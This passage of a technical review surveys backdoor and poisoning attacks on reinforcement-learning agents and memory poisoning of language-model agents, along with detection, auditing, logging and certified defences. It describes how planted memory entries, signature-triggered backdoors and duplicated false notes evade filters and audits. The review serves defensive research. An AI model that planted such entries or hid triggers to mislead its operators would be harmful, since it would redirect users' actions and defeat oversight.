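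This assumption failed for Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout agent. The agent took the target action on clean frames for two different reasons, so the clean frames alone formed two groups. Even when triggered frames made up 10% of the sample, they merged into one of those groups. Asking for three groups would have separated the triggered frames, but a real inspector would have had no reason to choose three.

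Vyas and colleagues still consider activations more promising than observations for detecting triggers. They cite a 2024 paper whose detector looks for unusual activation patterns while the agent runs. Three of them also wrote that paper, and they didn't test the detector on their two new attacks, so their preference needs independent support.

Another defence changes what the policy receives. Bharti and colleagues proposed it in 2022, with a proof. The operator records clean observations and finds the directions *u*₁, *u*₂, … in which they vary most. The first *d* of these directions form the safe subspace E. The defence then replaces each observation *s* with its projection onto E,

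Proj(*s*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ · *s*), summed over *i* = 1 to *d*,

and discards the rest. If the station had two level sensors, their readings would rise and fall together, so the main direction would be the one in which both are equal. Projecting a pair of readings onto it replaces both with their average. A pair of 160 and 180 cm becomes 170 and 170, and a trigger that depends on the difference between the sensors disappears. A trigger that consists of a particular sequence of levels, the same on both sensors, passes through unchanged.

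The proof excludes that second trigger by assumption. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) mainly requires that the trigger lie entirely outside the safe subspace, that clean observations stay within a bounded range in the discarded directions, and that triggered observations have a bounded average size. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the idea to controllers for mobile networks, adds a limit on how fast the policy's output can change as its input changes. When its trigger met these conditions, the defence fully restored performance with as few as eight clean observations, although the default was 2,048.

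Attackers have no reason to satisfy the first condition. According to Vyas and colleagues, later studies found that projection fails against more sophisticated triggers. It is also unclear how much projection harms performance when no trigger is present. In Breakout, it cut the agent's score by 52% in Yu and colleagues' tests but by only 6% in Chen and colleagues'. The two set-ups clearly differed, since the trigger cut the undefended agent's score by 93% in Yu's tests and by 29% in Chen's.

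### Where the clean baseline comes from

Every method needs some standard of what is normal:

| Method | Access it needs | Standard of normal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | Clean runs | A backdoor that hardly shifts them |
| Plan2Cleanse | Answers to queries, a simulator | Expected reward | Rare triggers, harm that the reward omits |
| Activation monitoring | The network's internal values | Clean observations | Triggers with ordinary activations |
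| Subspace projection | The policy's inputs | Clean observations | Triggers that resemble normal variation |

Clean observations are fairly easy to get. The station's operator could use readings checked against the wall gauge or generate them in a simulator. Observations from ordinary runs will usually work, because the trigger rarely appears unless an attacker supplies it.

A clean policy is much harder to get, and BehaviorGuard may need one. Yu and colleagues assume a defender who has only the finished, possibly backdoored policy. Calibrating the drift score on that policy's own runs makes any permanent shift part of the baseline, so the score can detect only the sudden change when a trigger appears. Detecting the permanent shift requires runs from a policy known to be clean. The utility could train one itself, but then it would have little need for the supplier's policy. Two clean policies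 can also behave differently because their training started from different random seeds.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better searches and baselines can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors. The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

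One way to build a hidden trigger uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and checked with a public key. A firm that trains a classifier to judge applications can build in a signature check that overrides the normal answer when part of an application is a valid signature of the rest. An inspector who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to see any difference. This works for any classifier, provided that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who reads the weights might notice the added check, but still couldn't find an input that activates it.

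The other construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this guarantee is stricter, because such an inspector can also run every test available to someone without the weights. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. The firm follows the agreed training method exactly, but draws those weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. For networks of cosine units, detecting the pattern is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the more common ReLU units, the proof relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph.

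Even unlimited computing power wouldn't expose a perfect illusory attack. Backdoored classifiers differ from clean ones, but finding the difference would take an infeasible amount of computation.

Both proofs are for classifiers, not for agents that act over many steps. But a policy that picks one of a few pump speeds also classifies its observations, so the signature construction should work for it too. No amount of planning would then find the trigger. The trigger does have to fit in the input, though. A common signature has 512 bits, which would take up at least 56 of the station's readings but would fit easily in a single camera frame.

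The stricter result is harder to apply to policies, because most have several layers and training changes all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that later work covers arbitrary networks using obfuscation, a cryptographic way to conceal how a program works, but that this is still impractical. Other researchers are making progress with different methods. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a statistical form of undetectability in networks with many layers.

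The cryptographic assumptions are unproven, but they appear to hold as of December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say that the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Several of those standards depend on lattice problems, so an efficient method for solving lattice problems would probably have affected the standards. If the scheme used in the signature construction were broken, an attacker could replace it with a sound one, as long as one-way functions exist. The standards don't rely on the planted clique problem, so the announcement is little evidence about whether that problem is hard.

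### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator can sometimes disable a backdoor even when an inspector can't tell the backdoored model from a clean one that looks the same, because disabling it only requires stopping the trigger from reaching the model intact.

Further training is an unreliable way to remove a hidden trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that ordinary gradient training leaves its weights unchanged, whatever data the operator uses. Supervising the original training works better, if the supplier agrees. The operator can provide the random numbers used in training and require a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed method. Such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they don't suit a supplier whose expertise lies in a secret training method.

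Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence for a finished model, in which the operator makes several copies of each input, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the triggered input and the original give nearly the same average, however maliciously the supplier designed the model. The averaged answers stay accurate if the right answer changes smoothly with the input, which depends on the task, not the supplier. Certificates can build on the same idea.

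*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses random self-reducibility, a property that lets the operator work out the answer for one input from the answers for random ones. The simplest example is a linear function, where *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). The operator picks a random *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second output from the first. In arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, *x* + *r* is equally likely to be any number, so a trigger in *x* never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when an attacker chose *x*. The method works only when the right answers have a known structure of this kind, and few control problems are as simple as a linear function.

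An easier option is for the station to round each reading to the nearest centimetre before the policy receives it. This removes any trigger hidden in the hundredths and raises the sensor's typical error only from 1 cm to about 1.04 cm, so the pump should work almost as well as before. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the size of the noise can prepare a trigger with larger changes. An attacker could get around rounding in the same way, for example by using three readings in a row that are each about 3 cm off. However, changes of that size are easier to see. An alarm for any three successive readings at least 2.5 cm from the expected level would catch this trigger, but would also raise about one false alarm a year.

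## Finding planted entries in a language-model agent's memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants an entry in a language-model agent's memory. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so inspecting the policy does not reveal the attack. When the agent retrieves the entry weeks later, it goes into the model's input as part of the agent's own past. A filter or an entropy monitor examines the source email or web page when it arrives, but nothing harmful happens that day. By the time something does, the source text may be long gone.

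MINJA, an attack published in 2025, showed that an attacker can plant entries in an agent's memory without access to the memory store. According to *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker only sends the agent queries, as any user might. The agent stores records of those conversations and later retrieves them as examples when it handles a victim's query. Dash and colleagues list memory-poisoning incidents involving Google's Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, citing a 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers for Azure.

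### How entries get in

Dash and colleagues describe four routes into long-term memory:

| Route | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request |
| Standing policy | Any text that seems worth keeping under the agent's general instructions | The model's judgement |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary of the session |
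| Experience to procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's judgement |

The last route can do the most damage because a stored procedure directly controls what the agent does next time. Some agents revise their procedures after each use and treat every run without an error as confirmation, so a planted step can become more entrenched over time.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. Both agents used the language model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, the planted text reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once stored, it changed the agent's behaviour in a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

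Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES stores information more freely and puts its memory into the model's input at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model issues a search. Restricting what an agent may store could therefore prevent more attacks than adding a detector. The rates may differ in real deployments, because many of the tests supplied the planted text in a labelled block instead of through a real web page or mailbox.

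### Logging the source of each write

According to Dash and colleagues, current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from. A write log would record each entry's source, session and time, and the text that led to it. Suppose a building firm's agent copies every invoice to the firm's accountant, and someone sends an email that plants a false address for the accountant in the agent's memory. If the firm later discovers that the email was fraudulent, it can use the log to find every entry that came from it.

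The agent can also use an entry's source when it retrieves entries. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemPoison*, a benchmark of 1,227 attacks on ten language models and three kinds of memory store. Each attack plants a single harmful entry, splits the harmful content across several entries that look innocent separately, or plants a dormant entry that matters only in a particular later situation, such as preparing a monthly report. The table gives the share of tests in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

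| Defence | Single entry | Split entries | Dormant entry | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Source weighting | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| Language-model judge | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Consistency check | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and source weighting | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

Newer models were not safer. Without a defence, the rate was lowest for GPT-4o, at 55%, and highest for GPT-5, at 67%. All the rates are probably somewhat too high, because when two people checked a sample of the answers, about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had counted as corrupted were ambiguous.

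Source weighting multiplies an entry's relevance to the query by a trust weight, which is 0.7 for text from the user, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. The agent then retrieves the three entries with the highest scores. This works against split attacks because they succeed only if the agent retrieves all the pieces at once. It does little against other attacks, because a lower weight matters only if a better entry is available. If the false address has a relevance of 0.9 and came from a tool, its score is 0.36, which is still higher than that of a trusted but unrelated note with a relevance of 0.2.

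Summaries are another weakness. Gao and colleagues give the agent's own summaries a weight of 0.9, even though a summary can contain planted text that would get only 0.3 or 0.4 by itself. Giving each summary the weight of its least trusted source would be safer, but it would make nearly every summary untrusted for an agent that reads the web all day.

### Reviewing entries before storage

Most existing filters for incoming text look for prompt injection, which is text meant to give the model instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on memory poisoning. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, flagged 68% of the poisoned inputs and 1% of the harmless ones. The worst did worse than chance, flagging 23% of the poisoned inputs and 53% of the harmless ones.

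PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of attacks that looked like ordinary information. In one of the paper's examples, a network guide falsely states that users normally re-enter their Wi-Fi password on a certain website. The statement gives no command, and plenty of genuine guides contain similar sentences. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 62%.

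If one input in 1,000 is poisoned, PromptArmor would raise about 15 false alarms for each attack it catches. That may be acceptable because the agent can hold back a flagged entry and ask the user to confirm it, which takes much less effort than sending an engineer to a pumping station. But users who are asked every day will probably start approving entries without reading them.

The judge in Gao and colleagues' table is a small language model that receives the proposed entry, its source and a summary of the existing memory. It cut the overall attack success rate from 63% to 18%. But no reviewer at this stage has access to the later queries, which determine whether a dormant entry does any harm.

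### Looking for contradictions

The consistency check compares each proposed entry with trusted entries already in the store. For each trusted entry it computes

risk = 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*,

where *a* is the overlap in wording, *s* is 1 if details such as email addresses disagree, and *u* is 1 if the new entry uses words such as "update" or "replace". It rejects the new entry if the highest risk exceeds 0.58.

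Suppose the firm's store has a trusted note with the accountant's address. A planted note gives a different address, has an overlap of 0.6 with the trusted note and includes the word "update". Its risk is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, so the check rejects it. If the accountant had changed address, a genuine note with the same wording would get the same score. To tell the two apart, the firm would have to phone the accountant on a number that didn't come from either note.

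This check reduced the success rate of single-entry attacks from 45% to 5%, but it was much less effective against split and dormant entries, which may not contradict anything when the agent stores them. The most effective defence combined the check with source weighting and a filter for entries unlike the existing memory. Used alone, a filter that rejected text to which the model assigned low probability barely reduced the attacks' success rate, to 59%, and cut accuracy on harmless tasks from 94% to 61%. Genuine entries often contain web addresses and code, while planted ones tend to be fluent prose.

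With either the consistency check or the combined defence, accuracy on harmless tasks stayed close to 94%. But those tasks couldn't show the effect of rejecting genuine updates, because the agent's original notes skipped both filters and no later updates arrived. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds to reject about 15% of clean entries. They also tested a control that rejects every update. Attacks against it succeeded 3.7% of the time, but when a task depended on a genuine update, the agent got only 2.2% right.

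### Auditing after harm

Reviews will miss some entries, and an operator may learn of them only when a customer complains. MemAudit starts from such an event and looks for the responsible entries. For each entry *m* that the agent retrieved, the auditor removes *m* from the store, repeats the retrieval and runs the agent again. The entry's influence is

influence(*m*) = *h*(original output) − *h*(output without *m*),

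where *h* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The auditor adds up the influence over all known harmful events. The idea resembles RONI, the training-data check that compares models trained with and without a record, but needs only another run of the agent. With 20 events and five retrieved entries in each, the audit takes 100 runs.

The second score comes from a graph that links entries with similar meanings:

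inconsistency(*m*) = Σ *w*(*m*, *m′*) × sim(*m*, *m′*), summed over the entries *m′* linked to *m*.

Here sim is the similarity of the two entries, and *w* measures how strongly they contradict each other, as judged by a small language model. After putting the two scores on a common scale, MemAudit ranks the entries by

0.6 × influence + 0.4 × inconsistency

and removes those at the top. It removes nothing until it has scored every event, because an early deletion could change the results of later runs.

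Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on two versions of MINJA. The first poisoned 20% of the agent's memory with examples that made it give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions containing a certain word. The second poisoned 15% of the memory with records that sent shoppers in a simulated online store to the attacker's chosen product. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

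| Entries removed | Questions | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 83.3% |
| Random entries | 74% | 87.3% |
| Entries that contradict their nearest neighbours | 58% | 78.3% |
| Highest influence only | 32% | 48.3% |
| Highest inconsistency only | 46% | 47.2% |
| Highest combined score (MemAudit) | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of entries at random didn't help, so MemAudit's ranking matters. The 0% success rates depend on the weight of 0.6. With weights of 0.4 and 0.8, the attack on questions still succeeded 34% and 29% of the time, and an operator wouldn't know the best weight in advance. For another model, DeepSeek, the paper gives both 10% and 0% for what appears to be the same test.

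The harm score also relied on knowledge of the attack. In the shopping test, an event counted as harmful only if the agent bought the attacker's product, and a real auditor wouldn't know at the start which product that was. The final test repeated the tasks that had supplied the harmful events. The results are good evidence that the method can repair known failures, but weaker evidence that it works on harm nobody has reported.

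When Gao and colleagues deleted entries they knew to be planted and repeated the retrieval, 90% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. Deletion can be incomplete, however, because some stores break one fact into several records. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies whether memory systems stop using revoked entries. In Graphiti and mem0, a filter that read the store's own revocation marks withheld every revoked fact. Zep splits a policy across several linked records and revokes only some of them, and an added guard caught only 4 of 14 cases. After an audit, the operator should therefore rerun the original request to check that the entry no longer has any effect.

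### When planted entries support each other

MemAudit becomes less effective as the share of planted entries grows. In the question-answering test, the attack succeeded 60% of the time after the audit when 25% of the memory was planted, and 90% of the time when half was. In the shopping test, it succeeded 86.7% of the time when 24% was planted, a rate no lower than without an audit.

Suppose the building firm's agent has retrieved a true note and two planted notes with the same false address. If the auditor removes one planted note, the agent still sends the invoice to the false address because of the other, so both planted notes have an influence of zero. The true note contradicts two entries, while each planted note contradicts only one, so if the similarities are equal, the true note gets twice the inconsistency score and the auditor deletes it first.

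Removing entries in pairs would expose the two notes, and five retrieved entries make only ten pairs. If the store holds more copies, however, each deletion could bring another copy into the results. When poisoning is this dense, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning the whole store. Restoring requires a copy saved before the attack, and the write log can help date the first planted entry.

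If a memory store has 30 genuine entries, an attacker needs to plant only ten to make up a quarter of it. The planted share of the retrieved entries probably matters more than the planted share of the whole store. An attacker who plants three notes about the accountant could fill most of the results for any question about invoices, even if the store holds thousands of notes on other subjects.

Split attacks should be easier to audit than repeated ones, because each piece contributes something the others lack. Gao and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the attacker's goal. Removing both pieces of a split attack lowered the score by 0.48 on average, and their figures imply that removing one lowered it by about 0.33. An audit that removes one entry at a time would probably find many split attacks.

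### True entries that mislead elsewhere

A memory entry can be correct for the cases it was learned from but wrong for others. *OEP*, by Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), studies agents that reflect on past cases and write general rules for themselves. The attacker, again an ordinary user, supplies unusual cases in which an unusual method is right, and warns that ignoring the method leads to disaster. In one example, the cases describe trips ruined by a hurricane and a blizzard. The agent concludes that it must check the weather before every booking, and later does so for an indoor business meeting.

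In an OEP attack, the agent writes the harmful rule itself, so a filter on incoming text has no false rule to find. Wang and colleagues tested an auditor, a language model that checked inputs and memories for harmful, false or illogical content. On school-level mathematics problems, the auditor reduced the success rates of four older attacks, including MINJA, to below 15%, but it reduced OEP's only from 59% to 40%.

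Without the warnings, OEP's success on mathematics fell from 59% to 15%, so correct but unusual cases are not especially dangerous by themselves. The disasters in the warnings are hypothetical, so an auditor that asked for evidence of each one might catch more attacks, although the paper doesn't test this. The attack also had little effect when the attacker supplied only a small share of the cases the agent reflected on.

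Two defences partly helped. The attack's success rate on mathematics fell to 37% when the agent searched for a wider range of cases before writing a rule, and to 29% when several agents debated the rule first.

A simpler check would be to test each new rule on ordinary tasks before storing it. In the basic agent, the attack cut accuracy on mathematics from 91% to 40%. On 30 verified problems, correct answers would fall from about 27 to 12, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The test should also count the agent's steps. In the tool-use experiments, accuracy fell only from 98% to 87%, while the average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.9. The extra steps waste money, but users might never report them, so an audit triggered only by complaints might never happen.

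### Memory reads that leave no log

An auditor also needs to know which entries the agent retrieved. Some agents read their memory by calling a tool, and the call appears in the log. In others, the surrounding software finds relevant entries and inserts them into the model's input without a tool call. Leong (2026) examines this difference in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, using attacks in which a planted address leads an agent to email an outsider or share a document with them.

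When the agent could get the address only through a logged tool, a memory read came before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks. When the software inserted the address, the log contained no read of it, but in one experiment the attacks still succeeded in 33 of 40 trials with GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 with GPT-4o. A detector that monitors only the agent's tool calls can't trace these attacks to memory, however good its model is, although it may still notice the suspicious email.

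An earlier version of the paper recommended first flagging sessions in which the agent reads its memory and then sends a message, and then checking the recipient. Leong has since withdrawn that recommendation because ordinary emails follow the same pattern, such as when an assistant looks up a client's address and then writes to the client. Across 13 models, the pattern appeared in 25% to 58% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions contained an attack, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real, which means at least about 25 false alarms for each real one.

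By itself, the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and combined with the read-then-send pattern it still flagged 45% of them. Leong had also trained a classifier with an AUC of 0.99, but every session in its training and test data was poisoned. The score therefore measures how well the classifier distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, and doesn't show whether it could distinguish an attacked agent from a healthy one.

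The missing reads are easier to fix than the false alarms. The software can log every retrieval as a separate event, including the ones the model didn't ask for. Leong points out that OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software logs, already defines such events. If each event lists the retrieved entries and the write log records their sources, the building firm could trace a misdirected invoice to the note with the false address, and from there to the email that planted it.

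## What can be guaranteed without detecting the attack

Good logs help an operator trace an attack once someone notices it, but a perfect illusory attack or a backdoor with a cryptographic trigger may go unnoticed forever. The operator can still limit the damage in advance with a certificate, which is a proof that no attack of a stated size can change an agent's action, or reduce its return by more than a stated amount. The proof covers every attack of that size, including undetected attacks and ones nobody has thought of yet.

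### Splitting the data between voters

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first practical certificates against poisoning for agents that learn from a fixed log. The operator splits the logged trajectories into, say, 50 parts, trains a separate policy on each part, and has the policies vote on every action. The operator assigns each trajectory to a part by hashing its contents, so a false trajectory added by an attacker can affect only one policy.

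Suppose that at a certain water level, 34 of the station's policies vote for full speed and 16 for half speed. An attacker who adds 8 false trajectories can change at most 8 votes, so full speed still wins 26 to 24. With 9, the attacker can force a 25 to 25 tie. COPA breaks ties by a fixed order of actions, so the tie changes the action only if half speed comes first. In general, the action is safe if the winning margin is more than twice the number of policies whose votes the attacker can change.

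Altering an existing trajectory counts as two changes because the new contents produce a new hash, which may move the trajectory from one part to another and affect both policies. The 34 to 16 vote is therefore safe against only four altered trajectories. The station's operator could avoid this double counting by assigning each day's log to a part by date, as long as the attacker can't change the dates.

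The operator never sees how policies trained on clean data would have voted, but the same argument also works starting from the votes of policies trained on the suspect log. If those policies vote 34 to 16 and the attacker affected at most 8 of them, the clean log would have led to the same action.

The vote can be much closer at critical moments. If it is 27 to 23 just before an overflow, two changed policies can force a tie. One version of COPA therefore adds up the votes from the last few steps. If the vote was 34 to 16 in each of the previous three minutes, the four-minute total is 129 to 71. One corrupted policy can shift that 58-vote lead by at most 8, so the attacker has to change eight policies instead of two. Adding up votes helped in Freeway, where the right action is usually the same from one step to the next. In Breakout and a driving simulator, voting on each step separately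 often gave stronger certificates.

COPA can also certify a minimum total reward for an episode. It works out every action that a given number of poisoned trajectories could cause, follows all the resulting episodes, and takes the lowest total. This works only in an environment without randomness, and the number of episodes to follow grows exponentially with their length. According to Liu and colleagues, COPA's reward certificates covered only 400 of Freeway's usual 2,000 steps and 75 of Breakout's 600.

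Voting also lowers performance, because each policy learns from a small part of the data. Splitting a year of the station's log among 50 policies would give each about seven days, and some would have no storms in their training data.

### Limiting the influence of each record

Liu and colleagues avoid the search through possible episodes. Their method, MuCD, uses differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop a published result from revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. A random training procedure M has this property for *r* changes if, for any two logs D and D′ that differ by at most *r* changes and any set S of policies,

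Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε and δ are small, training on either log produces nearly the same distribution of policies. MuCD achieves this by adding random noise to the policy's parameter updates during training. The noise keeps the policy from revealing much about a few records by limiting their effect on training, so it also limits how much an attacker can influence the agent through those records.

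The definition leads directly to a guarantee about returns. For returns between 0 and a maximum *b*, the expected return is the integral, over all levels *x* in that range, of the probability that the return exceeds *x*. Poisoning can reduce each such probability P to no less than e^(−ε)(P − δ). Integrating gives

J′ ≥ e^(−ε)(J − *b*δ),

where J is the expected return after training on the clean log and J′ the expected return after poisoning. With J = 80, *b* = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the guarantee is 0.607 × 79.9, or about 48. The value of ε rises with the number of changes, and the guaranteed return halves each time ε rises by another 0.69.

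An operator with a suspect log can't measure J, but this bound can be applied in reverse too. If the trained policy earns 48 in a verified simulator, a policy trained on a clean log would have earned at most about 79.

MuCD guaranteed a loss of at most 50% with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned in Freeway and up to 2.05% in Breakout, which is about 70 and 75 trajectories. Liu and colleagues give COPA's figures as 0.008% and 0.0075%. These percentages probably exaggerate the difference, because COPA's Freeway figure must refer to a much larger dataset, since 0.008% of MuCD's 976 Freeway trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory.

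A fairer comparison is the number of poisoned trajectories that leave an action unchanged, averaged over the steps of a game. Liu and colleagues measured it for both methods in the same setting. These results are for DQN, a standard learning algorithm:

| Game and defence | Score with clean data | Poisoned trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, none | 20.1 | no guarantee |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
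| Freeway, MuCD with medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, MuCD with high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout, none | 385.4 | no guarantee |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, MuCD with medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, MuCD with high noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

For about the same clean score, MuCD tolerated almost six times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA in Freeway but only slightly more in Breakout. The high noise setting lowered the clean score by 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout. With another learning algorithm, C51, the drop in Breakout was 74%. The guarantee applies to this lower score. A Freeway policy that scores 16 on clean data and keeps half of that under attack scores 8, which is 40% of an undefended policy's clean score.

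Other methods bound how much poisoning can affect the training calculation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes its certificates as sound but potentially incomplete, meaning that every certificate is correct but the method may fail to certify a model that is safe. The paper suggests combining such bounds with voting.

### Adding noise to observations

COPA and MuCD assume that the agent receives correct readings once it is running. Randomised smoothing deals with false readings by adding random noise to each observation before the policy receives it. The noise masks small changes, as in the noise-averaging defence against backdoors.

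Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound for whole episodes. The attacker's budget B is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the observations during the episode. If the agent achieves some result, such as getting through a storm without an overflow, with probability *p* when there is no attack, then under attack it does so with probability at least

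Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − B/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose the station's policy avoids an overflow 99% of the time with 10 cm of added noise, perhaps by averaging several readings. The bound then gives:

| Error in every reading | Duration | Budget B | Guaranteed chance of no overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
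| 1 cm | 1 hour | 7.7 cm | 94% |
| 1 cm | 3 hours | 13.4 cm | 84% |
| 1 cm | 1 day | 37.9 cm | 7% |
| 5 cm | 1 hour | 38.7 cm | 6% |

The proof has to cover an attacker who watches the episode and reacts to the noise already added, so the combined changes no longer follow a simple bell curve. Kumar and colleagues show that the worst-case attacker uses the whole budget on the first observation, so adapting gives no advantage in the worst case. They also construct an environment and a policy for which the bound is exact, so improving it requires further assumptions about the task.

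Earlier certificates guaranteed each action separately, and one changed action could make the guarantee for the total reward useless. With smoothing, the guarantee for the total reward holds even if some actions change. In CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, smoothed agents were guaranteed more reward than undefended agents earned under an actual attack. The smoothed agents earned much more under attack than they were guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues don't know whether the guarantee was lower than necessary for these tasks or the attack was weak. The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, for the same reason that the station's guarantee collapses over a day.

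Larger changes also reduced the benefit in experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, who measured performance instead of proving a bound. Smoothing improved performance under attack by 61% on average when the change at each step was limited to 0.05, compared with the 15% mentioned earlier for a limit of 0.2. The formula shows why a fourfold increase can matter so much. With *p* at 99%, the guarantee falls from 91% to 5% as B rises from σ to 4σ. More noise would restore the guarantee only if the policy still worked with such noisy readings.

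### Learning while someone interferes

An agent that never stops learning needs a guarantee about the reward it loses while learning. Theorists measure this loss by regret, the total reward the best fixed policy would have earned minus what the learner earned. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first bound on regret when an attacker can corrupt both the rewards and the environment's responses. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how that bound multiplies the ordinary regret by the amount of corruption and adds a term proportional to the corruption squared.

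Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, improved this to

regret of order √T + C,

where T is the number of episodes and C the total corruption. For each episode, they take the attacker's largest change to the expected outcome of any step, multiply it by the number of steps, and add the result to C. The table leaves out constant factors and uses 10,000 episodes with a maximum reward of 1 each, so no learner can lose more than 10,000.

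| Total corruption C | 2019 bound, (1 + C)√T + C² | 2021 bound, √T + C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 110 |
| 100 | No useful limit | 200 |
| 1,000 | No useful limit | 1,100 |

Under the newer bound, loss grows in proportion to corruption, and no learner can do better in general. Corruption below √T, which is 100 here, adds less loss than the learner would incur anyway while learning. But the omitted factors can be large. In one of the algorithms that Wei and colleagues build on, C is multiplied by the number of states times the number of actions, so the bound is a better guide to how the loss grows than to its size.

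The learner doesn't have to know C, the amount of corruption. Wei and colleagues run several learning algorithms together, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and pick one in each episode. An algorithm designed for little corruption has a guarantee about its rewards. If its rewards violate that guarantee, there was probably more corruption than it was designed for, and the learner can rely on an algorithm designed for more.

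An attacker who sees the learner's action before changing the reward is more dangerous. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains that many learners give extra weight to the results of actions they rarely try. If the learner tries an action 1% of the time, it multiplies each result by 100, along with any corruption in that result. The paper's algorithm limits the loss from corruption to order *d*C, where *d* is the number of features that describe an action. This matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. However, the guarantee applies to repeated choices without changing states, and the learner must know C.

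Even a good bound based on total corruption, C, gives little protection against an attacker who interferes briefly in every episode, because C then grows as fast as the number of episodes and the loss per episode never shrinks. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) avoids this by assuming that the attacker can change the environment's response only at a few fixed steps, such as when data pass through one vulnerable router. The average loss then shrinks towards zero however extreme the interference is. But if the vulnerable steps are consecutive, each additional one multiplies the bound by the square root of the product of the number of states and the number of actions, which is about 5.5 for ten states and three actions. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, its total loss also grows faster,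 as the two-thirds power of the number of episodes instead of the square root.

The structure of some tasks makes it hard for an attacker to force a given policy, and the test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues can identify these tasks. Their test also extends to sets of similar policies. Operators should use that version, because an attacker who can't force the exact target may settle for a similar policy.

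These results all assume that the learner observes the true state, so they don't cover false readings from a water-level sensor. They also limit only the total loss over many episodes, which doesn't protect residents if most of that loss comes from one flood.

### What a certificate leaves out

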